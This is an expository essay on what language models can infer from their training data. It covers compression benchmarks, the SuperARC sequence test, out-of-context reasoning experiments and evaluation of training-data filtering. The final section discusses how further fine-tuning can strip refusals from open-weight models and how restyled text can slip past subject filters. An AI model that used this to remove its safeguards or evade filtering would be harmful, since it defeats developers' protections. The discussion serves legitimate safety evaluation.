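Language models train on human writing instead of random programs, yet some can predict data unlike text. Genewein and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress small pieces of photographs to 48.0% of their original size and recorded speech to 21.0%. PNG, a standard image format, reduced the photograph pieces to 61.7%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

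Those percentages leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, compared with one gigabyte for the data it compressed. In Levin's theorem, a program's length includes any knowledge built into it, and here the program is larger than the data. Chinchilla's success is therefore weak evidence of what a reasoner without its training could find in the same gigabyte.

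Much smaller networks, with up to 20 million parameters, can beat standard compressors even when the compressed size includes the network itself, but only on the kinds of data they trained on. Models begin to do well on unfamiliar kinds of data somewhere between 20 million and a few billion parameters. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question where this happens and how much it depends on the training data.

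Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) claims to prove that training approximates Solomonoff's prior. It also reports that models classify text better when prompted with worked examples they were unsure about. This result is weak support for the claim, because many kinds of learner gain more from examples they find hard. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* rejects the comparison in its title.

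One test checks only whether the models behave like Bayesian reasoners of any kind. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian reasoner cannot expect its own forecast to drift in a particular direction, because it would already have moved the forecast there. Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models, according to Genewein and colleagues, who attribute the violations to the gap between a perfectly trained network and a real one.

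### The SuperARC test

In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether leading language models can find short descriptions. They gave each model 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. Correct formulas got full weight if they captured a pattern, a tenth if they only listed the positions of the 1s, and a hundredth if they copied out the sequence. The researchers then multiplied the score by a factor between 0 and 1, which was smaller when the formula compressed the sequence less.

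| Model | Patterns | Positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

*Selected results on the 100 binary sequences. The highest possible score is 1.*

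Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at this kind of reasoning while improving on tests designed around human abilities. But the zeros are hard to interpret, because a model can earn almost 0.01 by repeating each sequence, as several older models did. It seems more likely that the newer models attempted real formulas and got them wrong than that they lost the ability to copy a short string. The table's four newest models are in its last row, and AI companies have since released stronger ones.

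The researchers' method, which searches a very large number of small programs, gets a perfect score by design. It also supplies the measure of compression, so the test partly measures agreement with that method. With sequences this short, different formulas might score well under a different universal computer. The scores changed little when the researchers resampled the 100 sequences, but resampling doesn't show how much the scores depend on the prompt or the weights given to each type of answer.

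Models scored higher when the test included sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised many of these sequences from their training data, so they ranked the models on binary sequences alone.

In a separate experiment, three models built for forecasting time series predicted the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences that were simple by the researchers' measure, the best model, Lag-Llama, was right 70% of the time, and the other two were right about half the time, no better than guessing. If the measure is right, these sequences contained a usable pattern that the other two models missed. Similarly, if a model fails a test of what it has learned about people, its training data could still contain the evidence it needed.

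### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn a fact in training and use it later, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on a small dataset of descriptions of fictional chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When the researchers prompted the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German.

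In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on documents that each gave only part of the information needed to identify something. The models could work out what it was and use the answer in tasks unlike the ones they had trained on.

Suppose a model must infer which of 1,024 cities a code name stands for, and each training document gives the distance from that city to a well-known one. If one city in eight fits a typical distance, each document supplies three bits. One document leaves about 128 candidates. After four, the chance that any wrong city still fits is about 22%. The model never sees the documents together, so it must combine them during training.

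Success in such an experiment sets a minimum for how much information the data contain. If experimenters choose the city at random and a model names it correctly 90% of the time, Fano's inequality implies that the documents contain at least eight of the ten bits needed to identify the city. A far stronger reasoner with the same documents and background knowledge could do at least as well, but a system with no knowledge of geography might learn nothing about the city from the same distances.

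A later experiment tested something closer to learning about the people behind a dataset. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices that fitted a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. In some cases the models then described themselves as risky, although the training data contained only the choices. The trait was the model's own, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would infer the same trait in someone else.

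*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained models on claims from several sources, along with examples that agreed with some sources and contradicted others. The models absorbed more from the sources that the examples had shown to be reliable. A writer's reliability is a fact about a person, and a technical corpus could reveal it in the same way if some of its tables contained more errors than others.

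Networks also reconstruct hidden parts of the process that produced their data. Li and colleagues trained a model only on the moves of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. The rules determine the board from the moves, so the data already contained this information, and representing the board helps the model predict which moves are legal. Training would do much less to encourage a network to represent a fact about the people who compiled a table if that fact hardly affected the entries.

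In all these experiments, the hidden fact matters a good deal for the training task. In an ordinary corpus, the clues may be so sparse that a model never learns from them, just as models failed to learn the rare biographies that Gu and colleagues mixed into web text.

### Larger models and better prompts

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) added a made-up system of categories to the training data of partly trained models and measured how strongly they generalised over it. All the models saw the same added data, but larger models generalised less strongly, both in the Pythia family (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in the OLMo 2 family (1 billion to 7 billion).

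Larger models may generalise less because they can store more of the individual examples and so have less need for a general rule. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more rare facts, since recalling a fact and extending it to new cases are different tasks. In contrast to the effect of size, models that had more training on ordinary language before the categories were introduced generalised over them more strongly, with a few exceptions.

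The *Latent Taxonomies* result on model size applies only to a fixed amount of added data, so it doesn't show what the larger models would do with more examples. It also sets no limit on an ideal reasoner, which can both store the examples and find the rule.

The examples in a prompt also affect what a model infers. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models had to find hypotheses that explain observations about nested categories. When researchers added eight solved examples with category trees as tall as the test question's, the models gave more accurate and better hypotheses for trees with three or four levels. Eight examples that each had a single hypothesis and a one-level tree brought no significant improvement. A model that fails without suitable examples may therefore still be able to make the inference.

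Genewein and colleagues also cite evidence that language models often generalise more broadly from information in a prompt than from the same kind of information in fine-tuning data. Someone checking what a corpus reveals about its authors should therefore question both a model trained on the corpus and a model given parts of it in the prompt.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers can filter a subject out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. If a model knows a subject and has only learned to refuse questions about it, a little further training may remove the refusal, whereas a model that never saw the subject has to learn it.

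Filtering is harder because the same facts can appear in many forms. *Deep Ignorance* includes instructions for turning a scientific paper into a lively lecture that keeps all its numbers and technical terms. A filter that detects only the style of scientific papers could let the lecture through. *Deep Ignorance* also includes instructions for turning a paper into a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that is probably unique to it. These questions are useful for testing filtering because a model is less likely to answer them correctly from knowledge of related subjects.

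If a filtered model fails the exam, the information may be missing from its training data, or the model may have been unable to extract it. Developers can help distinguish these cases by planting a fact, such as twenty bits about an invented person, scattered through the corpus in the same indirect form as the facts they worry about. The model's failure on the real facts is evidence that the filter worked only if the model recovers the planted one. Even then, a stronger model might still find the real facts.

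In relearning tests, the documents used to teach a subject again add information of their own, so a model's success in learning from them doesn't show that the filtered data contained the subject. It is more useful to compare how many documents different models need. If a model trained on filtered chemistry relearns a removed topic from 1,000 documents, and one trained on unrelated text needs 5,000, the remaining chemistry has made the topic easier to learn, though it may not contain a single fact about it.

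Information about people is harder to infer than a scientific topic, because much of it lies in how people select and round their numbers. A developer could study this on a small scale with a program that simulates the makers of many technical corpora. The makers of each corpus would use a randomly chosen base between 2 and 20, and the program would then convert every number to binary. The developer would train a separate model on each corpus and try to tell from the model's answers which base its makers used. The choice of base carries about 4.2 bits. If the developer is right 90% of the time, the sharper version of Fano's inequality implies that at least 3.3 of those bits remained after the conversion, and a stronger reasoner could find them too. If the developer does no better than chance, a larger model might still have inferred the base from the rounding.
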